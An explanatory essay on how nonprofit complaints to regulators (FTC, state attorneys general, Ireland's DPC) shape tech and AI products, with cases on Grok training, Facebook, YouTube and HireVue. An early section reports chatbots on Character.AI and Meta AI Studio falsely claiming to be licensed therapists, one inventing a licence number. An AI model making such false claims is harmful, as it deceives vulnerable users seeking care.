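# Civil society complaints as outside oversight of AI products

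## What is a civil society complaint, and who receives it?

A civil society complaint is a formal filing in which a nonprofit group, independent of government and industry, asks a public authority to investigate or sanction a company. In June 2025, for example, a coalition of 22 consumer, privacy, labour and other groups filed one about Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, two services on which users create and talk to chatbot characters. The complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), describes test chats in which bots claimed to be licensed therapists. The coalition argued that these claims were deceptive and that the services enabled the unlicensed practice of medicine, and it asked officials to investigate and enforce the law.

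Most complaints contain facts, a legal claim and a requested remedy. Advocacy groups have sent them to privacy and consumer regulators for decades. The groups have no authority over the companies they complain about, so they try to get someone who does to act. Whether this can work for the catastrophic risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) depends first on what each kind of filing can force and who receives it.

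### What the three routes can compel

An organisation that wants a company to change a product can file a regulatory complaint, publish a letter or go to court.

A civil society complaint is easy to file. In the United States, the usual recipient is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), require no form, only a signed statement with the alleged violation, whatever evidence the complainant has, and the company's name and address. But the rules do not treat the complainant as a party to any proceeding that follows. A group that files has no right to see the evidence or question witnesses, and it may never learn that an investigation is under way, because the FTC ordinarily keeps its investigations secret. The filing binds neither the company nor the regulator. The attraction of filing is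 that the FTC may then use powers no private group has. Its investigators can demand internal documents, testimony and written answers, and can ask a court to enforce the demand.

A public letter is a published, signed demand to a company, regulator or government. It has no legal force, and the recipient doesn't have to reply. But unlike a complaint, which has to point to a law that the company may have broken, a letter can demand something that no law requires, such as a pause in development.

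A lawsuit is the only way for the organisation itself to win a binding order. Lawyers call a suit strategic litigation when the plaintiff wants to change a practice or rule as well as collect compensation. The most useful order for that purpose is an injunction, a court's command to do something or stop doing it. If a suit survives its early stages, the defendant must also hand over relevant documents, even if no regulator takes an interest.

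Many would-be plaintiffs cannot sue because they lack standing or a private right of action. Standing requires a sufficient personal stake in the dispute, usually an injury. A private right of action is a provision in a law that lets people or organisations, not only officials, sue over a breach of it. Someone whom a chatbot has deceived and harmed may well have standing but cannot sue under the federal ban on deceptive practices, because that law contains no private right of action and leaves enforcement to the FTC. An advocacy group may be unable to sue even under a law that allows private suits, because it has no injury of its own.

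Groups often use several routes at once. The therapist complaint reached the public through a 404 Media exclusive, *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, so it partly served as a public letter. One of the complaint's signatories, the Tech Justice Law Project, was also helping to sue Character.AI over the death of a teenager who had used the service heavily. That suit had survived the defendants' motion to dismiss in May 2025.

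### Who receives a complaint

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of its founding act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) defines both terms in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because the definition of unfairness includes likely injury, the agency can act before anyone has been hurt.

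Deception is usually the easier of the two to argue, because the complainant can compare a company's conduct with its published rules and promises. The therapist complaint did this repeatedly. A bot on Meta's service promised that everything a user wrote would stay "completely confidential", while Meta's privacy policy allowed the company to use what it collected for advertising and product development. Both companies' terms told users not to seek professional advice from the bots or offer it through them, yet both hosted and promoted bots that presented themselves as therapists. Section 5 is also flexible. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the FTC has used it to police privacy and cybersecurity, which the statute does not explicitly assign to the agency.

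If an investigation gives the FTC "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, the FTC can bring charges before an administrative judge. (The charging document is also called a "complaint".) A company that would rather settle can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. The FTC publishes the terms for thirty days of public comment, then decides whether to make them final. If it does, the settlement becomes a consent order, which imposes binding duties on the company. Each violation of a final order carries a civil penalty, which a first violation of Section 5 ordinarily does not. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction, including against a company that is only "about to violate" the law.

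State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, are the other main American recipients. They enforce state consumer laws. According to the legal handbook chapter *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, most of these laws either openly copy the FTC Act or are interpreted using decisions under it, so a single set of facts can support a complaint in nearly every state. Attorneys general also supervise charities, which matters where a nonprofit controls an AI developer, and in some states they enforce AI law. The therapist coalition wrote to the attorneys general of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and to the mental health licensing boards in each, which enforce separate rules about who may call themselves a therapist. The coalition thus contacted more than a hundred offices, any of which could act even if the others did not.

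In Europe the usual recipient is a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. The GDPR gives complainants much more than American law does. Anyone who believes that a company has mishandled their personal data has a right to complain, and can authorise a nonprofit to do it for them. The authority must look into the complaint and report on its progress or outcome, and if the complainant hears nothing for three months, they can take the authority to court. The authority can order a company to stop processing data, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue companies under the GDPR in national courts, which refer disputed points of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so a complaint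 about an AI model has to show how personal data is involved.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), gives the standard explanation of why a government would rely on outsiders to find violations when it could send inspectors. The paper is about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Many observers at the time thought that Congress barely did so, and McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these critics were looking for only one kind of supervision.

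In "police patrol" oversight, officials examine a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, to catch and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine what agencies do, accuse them of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agencies, the courts or Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the annual hearings on agency budgets as an example of police patrol oversight. Its fire alarm example is from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care in government hospitals, and Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

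McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would prefer alarms out of self-interest. As Magazinnik (2020) sets out the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, members of Congress want re-election, so they want to claim credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes up their time and turns up many violations that no voter cares about. An alarm shifts the work of watching to interest groups, and it rings only where somebody is upset enough to pull it, so legislators who respond can earn thanks. On this view, a Congress that rarely inspects its agencies may still keep them under control. The prospect of an alarm may also deter an agency from committing violations.

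The theory also applies to AI companies, except that the regulator is the overseer and the company is the party being watched. The FTC can patrol by ordering companies to answer questions for broad studies that have no particular suspect, or it can wait for complaints. The GDPR's right to complain and every private right of action are alarm boxes in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because a legislature created them so that other people would watch for violations.

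But a fire alarm system needs outsiders who can see what is going wrong. Magazinnik lists access to information as its first component, followed by standing to challenge decisions in court and help for people who want to act together. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) argues that fire alarms work badly for intelligence agencies because secrecy leaves so few outsiders able to raise one. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described intelligence to Grossman and Simon as "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. Congress had to depend on leaks, such as the one behind the *New York Times* report on warrantless wiretapping.

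Outsiders can see only part of what an AI company does. Any user could open the therapist bots, and the coalition built its case from its own test chats, the companies' published terms, press reports and outside research. But outsiders cannot use a company's unreleased models or read its unpublished test results.

Employees and paid auditors, unlike civil society organisations, can see inside a company. Employees may see a dangerous test result on the day it appears, but they owe their employer confidentiality and may lose their jobs for speaking. Grossman and Simon describe the same problem among intelligence officers, who face investigations and attacks on their character after a leak. Paid auditors get access by contract, so the company they examine usually chooses them, sets the scope of their work and decides how much of it to publish. Individual consumers see only what happened to them.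 The FTC has told consumers that it cannot resolve individual problems but can act when it sees a pattern of possible violations. An advocacy organisation can find that pattern and attach a legal argument to it. It does not answer to an employer or a client, though it does have funders and causes of its own.

Those causes make it harder for whoever receives a complaint to know whether to trust it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this difficulty. A legislator must choose between an agency's proposal and the status quo, which are two points on a line. The legislator and an informant each have an ideal point on that line and prefer whichever option is closer to it. The informant may know where the proposal falls when the legislator does not. If both would prefer the same option, the informant has no reason to lie. Otherwise, the legislator has to consider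 what the informant would lose by lying, or spend resources investigating directly. The therapist coalition wanted Character.AI to bar users from creating such bots. An agency that wanted only truthful labels on them would have a different ideal point, and would have good reason to check the coalition's evidence.

Bias also affects which problems get reported. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives an example from teaching: students complain to a professor about unexpectedly low marks but never about unexpectedly high ones. Similarly, advocacy groups report products they think are too dangerous, but seldom complain that a company has been too cautious in holding one back. The paper also describes a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which a "sentinel" (its term for a watcher) with extreme views reports so many marginal cases that the overseer stops listening.

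Evidence that is easy to check can partly make up for distrust of the people complaining. In their analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's warnings can inform voters well if voters can verify them with almost no effort. The therapist complaint contains a good example of such evidence. The coalition created a "trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The bot still claimed a North Carolina licence and supplied a number, 5255. The state board's public look-up tool showed no licence holder with that number. An official who distrusted the coalition could repeat the search in a minute.

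An alarm also needs someone to respond to it, and this is where the analogy with Congress is weakest. Legislators respond because voters may reward them. The FTC's commissioners are not elected, they have far more possible cases than their staff can handle, and American law generally lets them decline a case without defending the choice in court. A European authority has to give the complainant some reply, but the FTC did not have to give the therapist coalition a decision or tell it whether an investigation had been opened.

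## How does a complaint change a product, and how can one tell that it did?

On 7 May 2024, X (formerly Twitter) began using its European users' public posts to train its AI chatbot, Grok. Euroconsumers, a European consumer group, and noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to regulators. By September, X had agreed to permanently stop using some of the posts, and Euroconsumers announced a victory. To judge whether its complaint brought about the change, it helps to look at the steps involved, since a complaint can fail at any of them. The group must gather evidence, find a legal theory, and file and publicise the complaint. The regulator must then take it up, investigate and obtain a remedy, and the company must comply.

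### From evidence to compliance

Outsiders can add to the evidence they already see by using a product and exercising their legal rights. In *Complaint pursuant to art. 77 of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, Scialdone (2024), Euroconsumers' head of litigation, describes how he did this as an ordinary X user. In June 2024 he asked X to confirm its legal basis for training AI on his data, and five weeks later X replied that his question did not concern its privacy policy. In July he formally objected to the training and, by his account, got no answer in the time the law allows. Both exchanges became exhibits. But he could not see how much data X had used. According to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*, X's lawyer later told the Irish High Court that it was less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. No outsider could check that figure. Many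 possible complaints are probably never written because nobody outside the company knows that there is a problem.

The complainant then has to show that the evidence amounts to a breach of some law. Users' dislike of having their posts turned into training data is not enough. Scialdone alleged five breaches of the GDPR. The central one concerned "legitimate interest", a ground on which a company may use personal data without consent. The company's purpose must be legitimate, the use must be necessary for it, and the person's own rights must not outweigh it. Scialdone argued that the training failed on necessity because X could have asked its users for consent. He also argued that X had ignored his objection, which would be a breach even if the regulator rejected his other claims. A complaint usually fails at this step when the harm is real but no law that the regulator enforces forbids it.

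Complaints are easy to file, so regulators receive many of them. Scialdone's went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which takes the lead on X because the company's European base is in Dublin. In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had 295 staff. Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2025* adds that many complainants now use AI tools in their correspondence, which makes filing even easier. Publicity is one way for a group to keep its complaint from being overlooked.

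Most complaints that groups file probably go no further than the regulator's decision about how to handle them. The FTC may decline to act. The DPC has to handle each complaint, but it can do so without requiring any change to the product. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* notes that the DPC encourages "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the person who complained. Someone who wanted a copy of their data gets it, and the company carries on as before. Even a well-argued complaint about a whole product may not lead to action. Scialdone also filed one about LinkedIn, whose conduct he considered the same as X's. In Euroconsumers' *Data empowerment victory* (2024), he protested that regulators had acted against X and Meta but not against LinkedIn.

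Investigations take time, and the company can keep releasing products in the meantime. The DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether the Grok training was lawful (Data Protection Commission, 2025), eleven months after the training began. Physical inspection plays a small part. The DPC made 13 site visits in 2025, and Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* lists restaurants, doctors' surgeries and solicitors' offices among the premises. Investigations often end in a settlement or last until the company has replaced the product.

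A remedy may also be narrower than the complainant wanted, or may not survive a court challenge. In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million for breaching European privacy rules and banned certain data transfers. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that the ban was under review again.

Finally, somebody has to check that the company did what it promised. Only the company can see whether a new privacy setting keeps a user's posts out of the training data, though anyone can see that the setting exists. X added a dedicated opt-out for Grok in mid-July 2024, then admitted to the DPC that "a technical mistake" had kept it from reaching all users at once. Without that admission, outsiders might never have known the extent of the failure.

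### Shorter paths

Many changes happen without a ruling. A company that expects trouble may prefer a small concession to a fight. X added its opt-out before the DPC went to court, and Meta paused its own AI training on European posts in June 2024 without any court case.

Companies make some concessions before launch, when the public has nothing to complain about yet. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process through which the Commission's staff influence the design of AI products before they reach the European market. The Commission discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Advocacy groups may not know about these talks, so a group that complains about a product in the meantime can easily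 mistake the result of the talks for its own success.

Investors and business customers can also react to a complaint. A bank that builds a service on another company's model may have to answer to its own regulators, so an accusation that the developer trained the model unlawfully gives the bank a reason to demand assurances or choose another supplier. An investor may worry about fines or the cost of retraining. These pressures can work much faster than an investigation, but they are hard to document because contract negotiations are private.

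Legislators may also take up the issue, as Congress did after reports that veterans had died while waiting for hospital care. A new law can bind companies that nobody complained about, but it usually takes years, and by then the complaint is one influence among many.

News coverage can also prompt a regulator to act, as a complaint can. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), users discovered in January 2026 that Grok could produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The DPC opened an inquiry the following month. Gript reported that the DPC had been in contact with X since the first media reports.

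### Three tests of causation

The people involved are unreliable sources on what caused a change. Advocacy groups need successes to show their funders, regulators like to credit their own vigilance, and companies prefer to say they were planning the change anyway. Three tests help to assess these claims.

The simplest test is the order of events. A complaint cannot have caused a change that the company had already made or decided to make. If the company decided on the change after the complaint, that proves little, because a regulator may have been working on the same issue long before the complaint arrived.

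Another sign that a complaint changed a product is a match between what the complainant demanded and what the company did. The match is good evidence if the demand was specific and unusual and the company did exactly what was asked. A general demand, such as that the company obey the law, tells us little because almost any improvement would match it.

The hardest part of judging a complaint's effect is working out what would probably have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but some evidence comes from what the regulator was already doing, whether companies made similar changes when nobody had complained, and what became of similar complaints elsewhere. A complaint that brought a change forward by six months, or made it broader, contributed to it even if some change was coming anyway.

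### X and the training of Grok

On 8 August 2024, X gave the High Court an undertaking, a formal promise, to stop using certain European data to train Grok. noyb filed nine complaints about the training, which Euronews (2024) and Fortune's *Elon Musk's X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024) both date to 12 August. Because the complaints came four days after the undertaking, they could not have caused it.

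The Euroconsumers complaint is a harder case. Scialdone signed it in Rome on 5 August, three days before the undertaking, and the lawyers Kelly and O'Shea wrote that the DPC's court case was issued "on foot of" it. The dates make this very unlikely. The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024) reports that the DPC went before the judge on Tuesday 6 August, the day after Scialdone signed. The judge remarked that day that the two sides had already exchanged extensive correspondence. (The DPC's later statement gives 8 August, the date of the main hearing, which makes the gap look longer than it was.) The DPC said it had asked X to stop the training or delay the next version of Grok, and that X had refused. Irish Legal News' *DPC launches High Court proceedings over X’s AI tool* reported X's statement that it had been working with regulators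 on Grok since late 2023. Scialdone's complaint cites a newspaper report of 26 July in which the DPC called itself "surprised" by X's conduct and promised to look further.

The hearing on 8 August points to more immediate causes. The DPC's lawyer said the matter had become urgent because X had confirmed in correspondence when the training began. X wanted more time to prepare its defence, but the judge, Leonie Reynolds, would not grant an adjournment without an undertaking, so X gave one.

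The undertaking's terms also fit the DPC's grievance better than the two groups' grievances. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), the undertaking covered personal data in public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. For most of that period users had no dedicated opt-out, and when one arrived it did not reach everyone at once. This delay troubled the judge. Scialdone had asked for an order to stop using affected users' data for AI altogether, so he got part of what he wanted. noyb wanted X to obtain consent first, which the undertaking did not require. heise online's *Noyb vs X* quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, complaining that the DPC had not challenged the legality of the training itself. According to the headline of Desmarais's *Irish court drops privacy case after X agrees*,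 X promised never to train Grok on European users' tweets, which greatly overstates the undertaking.

X would probably have given the undertaking even if nobody had complained, since the DPC was already preparing its case and has since won similar concessions by itself. In November 2026 X stopped training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) attributes this to a request from the DPC. On 4 December the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages. Neither account mentions a complaint. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 companies knew that the DPC was willing to go to court, which may have made them more likely to give way. In the LinkedIn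 case, by contrast, Scialdone had filed a similar complaint, but no regulator had acted on it by September 2024.

The evidence that complaints influenced what came next is somewhat stronger. On 4 September the court struck out the case after X agreed to follow the undertaking permanently. The same day, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. Commissioner Dale Sunderland said the opinion would help with a number of complaints about AI training at various companies. Those complaints thus gave the DPC one more reason to ask, although it had already told the court in early August that it intended to consult the board.

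It is less clear whether noyb's complaints led to the inquiry of April 2025. The inquiry came after the complaints and examined whether the training was lawful at all, the question noyb had accused the DPC of avoiding. But the DPC had said on 8 August, before noyb filed, that it would keep examining whether X complied with the GDPR. noyb may have influenced the inquiry's scope or timing, though the public record does not show whether the DPC would have opened it anyway.

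### A field experiment on complaints

The best way to find out what would have happened without a complaint is to choose the targets of complaints at random. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) did this with polluting firms in China in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*. The Chinese government requires major polluters to run automatic monitors that publish their emissions every hour. Local regulators can therefore see when a firm exceeds the limits, yet more than a third of the monitored firms exceeded them in 2019.

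The researchers randomly assigned one seventh of the 24,620 firms to a control group, five sevenths to private appeals and one seventh to public appeals. Volunteers never complained about firms in the control group. From May to December 2020, whenever the data suggested a violation, graduate students who did not know the firm's group checked that the violation was real. If the firm was in an appeal group, a volunteer then complained, at most once a week per firm. Private appeals went to the regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the firm by telephone. Public appeals used much the same wording but appeared on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and tagged the local regulator. The volunteers filed 2,941 appeals in all.

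Firms in the control group broke the limits on about 0.94% of days. Private appeals cut that rate by about 24%, and public appeals by about 62%. Public appeals also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private appeals on emissions were too small to distinguish from chance. These averages include firms that never broke the limits during the experiment and so never drew an appeal. Nearly all the improvement came from firms that had broken the limits in the weeks before the experiment began.

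To find out why publicity mattered, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to about 15.5% of the unpromoted posts, and the extra attention raised the reply rate by around 40%. It also doubled the length of the replies and increased documented on-site inspections by nearly 65%. Local officials had told the researchers that they were under pressure to protect economic growth, but that public unrest over pollution could end their careers, so a visible complaint gave them more reason to act. The appeals gave regulators no new information about emissions, because the monitors' readings were already public.

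The gains do not seem to have come from regulators shifting their attention away from other firms. The researchers tested for this by opening 95% of firms to appeals in some cities and 70% in others. Firms in the control group did no worse in the cities with more appeals.

The experiment offers little evidence that companies respond to public embarrassment alone. Makers of finished goods, which might be expected to care most about their image, did not respond consistently more than other firms. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that firms had no general interest in answering citizens unless regulators might make trouble for them. However, private calls to the firms worked about as well as private appeals to the regulators, which does not fit easily with that conclusion.

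The most useful lesson for AI is that a regulator who already knows about a problem may work harder on it once the public is watching. This could apply to Grok, since the DPC was in contact with X well before users noticed the new setting in July 2024. But the effect may be larger or smaller for AI products. The Chinese monitors had already measured the violations against a numerical limit, and a volunteer could file an appeal in under five minutes. Someone complaining about an AI product often has to uncover the facts and then argue that they amount to a breach. Such a complaint might achieve more because it gives the regulator new information, or less because the company can dispute it.

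The regulators' motives differ, too. Officials at the FTC or the DPC do not face the same career risk from local protests, and the researchers' own summary, VoxChina's *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, limits the finding to "a context like China". Compliance was also unusually easy, because almost all the large polluters the researchers visited already had the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save money. Adding an opt-out to a chatbot may be about as easy, but retraining a model is not. The volunteers also complained only after a firm had broken the limits, usually in a way it could correct the next day. A 62% cut in such violations is a large gain for air quality, but complaining after the first violation is too late if that violation is a catastrophe.

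## What have complaints to US regulators changed?

The best-known American complaints about technology companies came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington. EPIC complained to the FTC about Facebook in late 2009 and about Google in early 2010. By the end of 2011, both companies had agreed to twenty-year consent orders. The orders addressed issues EPIC had raised, but they changed the companies' products much less than their length and detail suggest. Advocates still cite the two cases as proof that a complaint can discipline a very large company.

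### Google Buzz

On 9 February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service, Gmail. Gmail users saw a message with two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". According to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*, both buttons switched Buzz on. Buzz made each user a list of people to follow, taken from the contacts they emailed and chatted with most, and other people could see it. Some users found that the list revealed their contact with an ex-spouse, a patient or a competitor.

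Thousands of people complained to Google, which had changed Buzz twice by 13 February. After the changes, users could choose from suggested contacts before following anyone. EPIC filed its complaint on 16 February, so it cannot have caused that redesign, and the FTC said Google made the changes in response to users' complaints. EPIC wanted further changes because strangers could still follow a user automatically until the user blocked them, and Google had never asked users for permission to turn their email contacts into a social network.

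EPIC can more plausibly claim credit for the consent order. The FTC began investigating after EPIC filed its complaint. It announced a settlement on 30 March 2011 and made it final that October. The FTC charged Google with breaking its own privacy policy by using Gmail information for a different purpose, as EPIC had alleged. The order barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information with third parties in new ways. Google also had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, which no earlier FTC settlement had required, and pay for independent audits every two years for twenty years. Still, the FTC might have brought the same charges without EPIC, because the launch had angered thousands of people and been widely covered in the technology press.

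### Facebook

In December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that information some users had set to private, such as their lists of friends, became public. EPIC and other groups complained to the FTC that year and again in 2010. In November 2011 the FTC announced a settlement of eight charges. The charges covered much more than the December change. For example, Facebook had told users that they could limit what they shared to "Friends Only", but the apps their friends used could still collect it. It had also promised not to share personal information with advertisers, but it did share it.

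The order resembled Google's. Facebook had to obtain "affirmative express consent" before overriding anyone's privacy settings, cut off access to a deleted account within thirty days, and submit to outside audits every two years. According to EPIC's *In re Facebook*, EPIC used the public comment period to ask that Facebook also restore the settings users had in 2009, show users all the data it held on them, and stop building facial recognition profiles without consent, and that the audits be published. The FTC made the settlement final in August 2012 unchanged, so Facebook never had to undo the settings change that had prompted the complaint.

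Facebook made other concessions while the complaints were pending, and some did not last. In January 2011, after EPIC and others objected, it suspended a plan to give app developers access to users' home addresses and phone numbers. Within weeks it told two members of Congress that it would go ahead with the plan. That June, EPIC asked the FTC to require opt-in consent for Facebook's automatic photo tagging. The next month Facebook agreed to run advertisements showing users how to opt out, but EPIC attributes this to a letter from Connecticut's attorney general.

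### Who can enforce an order?

On 24 January 2012, three months after the FTC's order against Google became final, the company announced that from 1 March it would combine each user's data from across its services into a single profile. EPIC considered this a breach and sued the FTC on 8 February to make it enforce the order.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the suit sixteen days later. Her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012), relies on the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, prison inmates had tried to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in executions. The Supreme Court held that an agency can generally decide for itself not to enforce a law, unless Congress has supplied standards that a court can apply. The Court reasoned that an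 agency is better placed than a court to judge whether it would win and whether its staff could do more good on another case.

EPIC pointed out that under the FTC Act anyone who violates a final order "shall forfeit" a penalty. Jackson answered that this placed a duty on the violator, not on the FTC. The consent order gave instructions only to Google, so it did not oblige the FTC to act either. She also doubted that the suit was ready for a court, since EPIC had not asked the FTC to act before suing and Google's policy had not yet taken effect. She took no position on whether the policy breached the order. According to EPIC, the appeals court upheld the ruling on 5 March, four days after the policy took effect.

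An organisation can therefore persuade the FTC to investigate a company, charge it and impose an order, and still have no way to make the FTC enforce that order. The same would be true of an order against an AI developer.

The FTC did enforce the Google order that year, but over different conduct. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would block a certain advertising cookie, a small file used for tracking, and then placed the cookie anyway. In August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, which the FTC called its largest penalty for violating one of its orders. The FTC could impose this penalty only because the Buzz order was in force, so EPIC's complaint may have contributed to the fine even though it did not mention the Safari conduct.

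Facebook's order had no such early test. *EPIC FOIA* (Dissent, 2019), a privacy blogger's post from March 2019, republished EPIC's announcement that the FTC had confirmed more than 25,000 pending complaints about Facebook. EPIC said the FTC had taken no enforcement action against the company since announcing the order in 2011. The count includes consumers' individual reports, which the FTC does not try to resolve, so many would have stayed "pending" however well Facebook behaved. Even so, the FTC relies on complaints to alert it to problems, and it had received a great many about Facebook.

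The audits gave no warning either. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already harvested data on 87 million users through an app. Emails that EPIC obtained under freedom of information law show that FTC staff had doubts about the scope of the 2015 and 2017 assessments.

The FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook, after newspapers reported on Cambridge Analytica. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) alleged that apps had continued to collect data about users' friends until at least June 2018, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. This was essentially the "Friends Only" problem from the 2011 charges, still present almost six years after the order became final. EPIC argues that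 enforcing the order would have prevented the Cambridge Analytica affair. That is plausible, because the FTC knew in 2011 that data could leave Facebook this way, but an agency relying on PwC's reports might not have noticed that the problem remained.

The 2019 settlement changed more inside Facebook. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally every quarter and could face criminal penalties if he did so falsely. Facebook also had to ask users before extending facial recognition beyond what it had disclosed, which met part of what EPIC had asked for eight years earlier. EPIC still thought the settlement left Facebook's data collection largely unchanged and tried to join the case to oppose it. The judge denied EPIC's request and approved the settlement in April 2020, while calling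 Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning".

### YouTube and children's data

A complaint about YouTube produced a faster and clearer result. In April 2018 the Center for Digital Democracy (2018), the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (later renamed Fairplay) and other groups asked the FTC to investigate Google under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). This law requires a service directed at children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. Google had said that YouTube was only for people aged 13 and over. The groups pointed to channels such as ChuChuTV Nursery Rhymes, and said that Google had no children's privacy policy and did not try to get parents' consent. Fairplay added in the groups' announcement that 80% of American children aged 6 to 12 used YouTube.

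The FTC began its investigation the same month, according to the law firm Willkie's *YouTube settles COPPA complaint for $170 million* (2019). The FTC and New York's attorney general quoted Google's sales pitches in their charges. Google had told the toy company Mattel that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11", but had told an advertising company that YouTube had no users under 13.

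In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million and to build a system for channel owners to mark videos made for children. In January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on those videos. The FTC thanked the coalition for "valuable information". Regulators do not often give credit so openly, and other evidence also suggests that the complaint contributed to the outcome. The investigation began immediately after the complaint, and YouTube ended the practice that the groups had identified. COPPA had been law since 1998 and children's channels had been on YouTube for years, so there is little reason to think the FTC was about to act anyway.

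The coalition did not get everything it asked for. It had urged the FTC to hold YouTube responsible rather than shift the work of compliance to video creators, but the labelling system shifted much of that work to them. EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children’s Privacy* (2019) records that Rebecca Slaughter, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, wanted a "technological backstop" to catch children's videos that nobody had marked. The groups had also asked the FTC to make Google pay $100 million into a fund for children's programmes without advertising. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* notes that the settlement contained no such fund, but that Google then announced $100 million for children's content on its own initiative. The matching sum is unlikely to be a coincidence, though Google had not promised that the programmes would be free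 of advertising.

The change also had drawbacks. *COPPAcalypse?*, a study of 5,066 leading American channels, compares those that made children's videos with those that did not, before and after January 2020. Relative to the others, the children's channels produced 18% less content and lost 20% of their views. They also made less original material, and the largest of them gained a greater share of the audience. Fairplay replied that children need good programmes more than an endless supply. The study measures only videos and viewing, so it doesn't show whether less tracking was worth the loss.

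### HireVue's face analysis

EPIC's complaint about HireVue was an early test of the same approach on an AI product. HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video and uses algorithms to rate them. When EPIC filed the complaint on 6 November 2019, the software analysed applicants' facial expressions as well as their answers. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company falsely denied using facial recognition and used a secret algorithm to judge people. EPIC also thought the tools were unproven and prone to bias.

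HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces in March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint, according to the human resources association SHRM. The company announced the change in January 2021, and EPIC (2021) described it as coming a year after the complaint. The shorter gap makes EPIC's influence more likely, but HireVue said it stopped because its research had found that analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that their faces no longer added anything useful.

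In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), HireVue's chief data scientist said that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive said the data "wasn't worth" the concern it caused. Kahn concluded that the company had dropped facial monitoring partly in response to criticism, of which EPIC's complaint was the most formal example. Academics and legislators were also criticising such tools, and Illinois had passed a law requiring applicants' consent before software analysed their videos.

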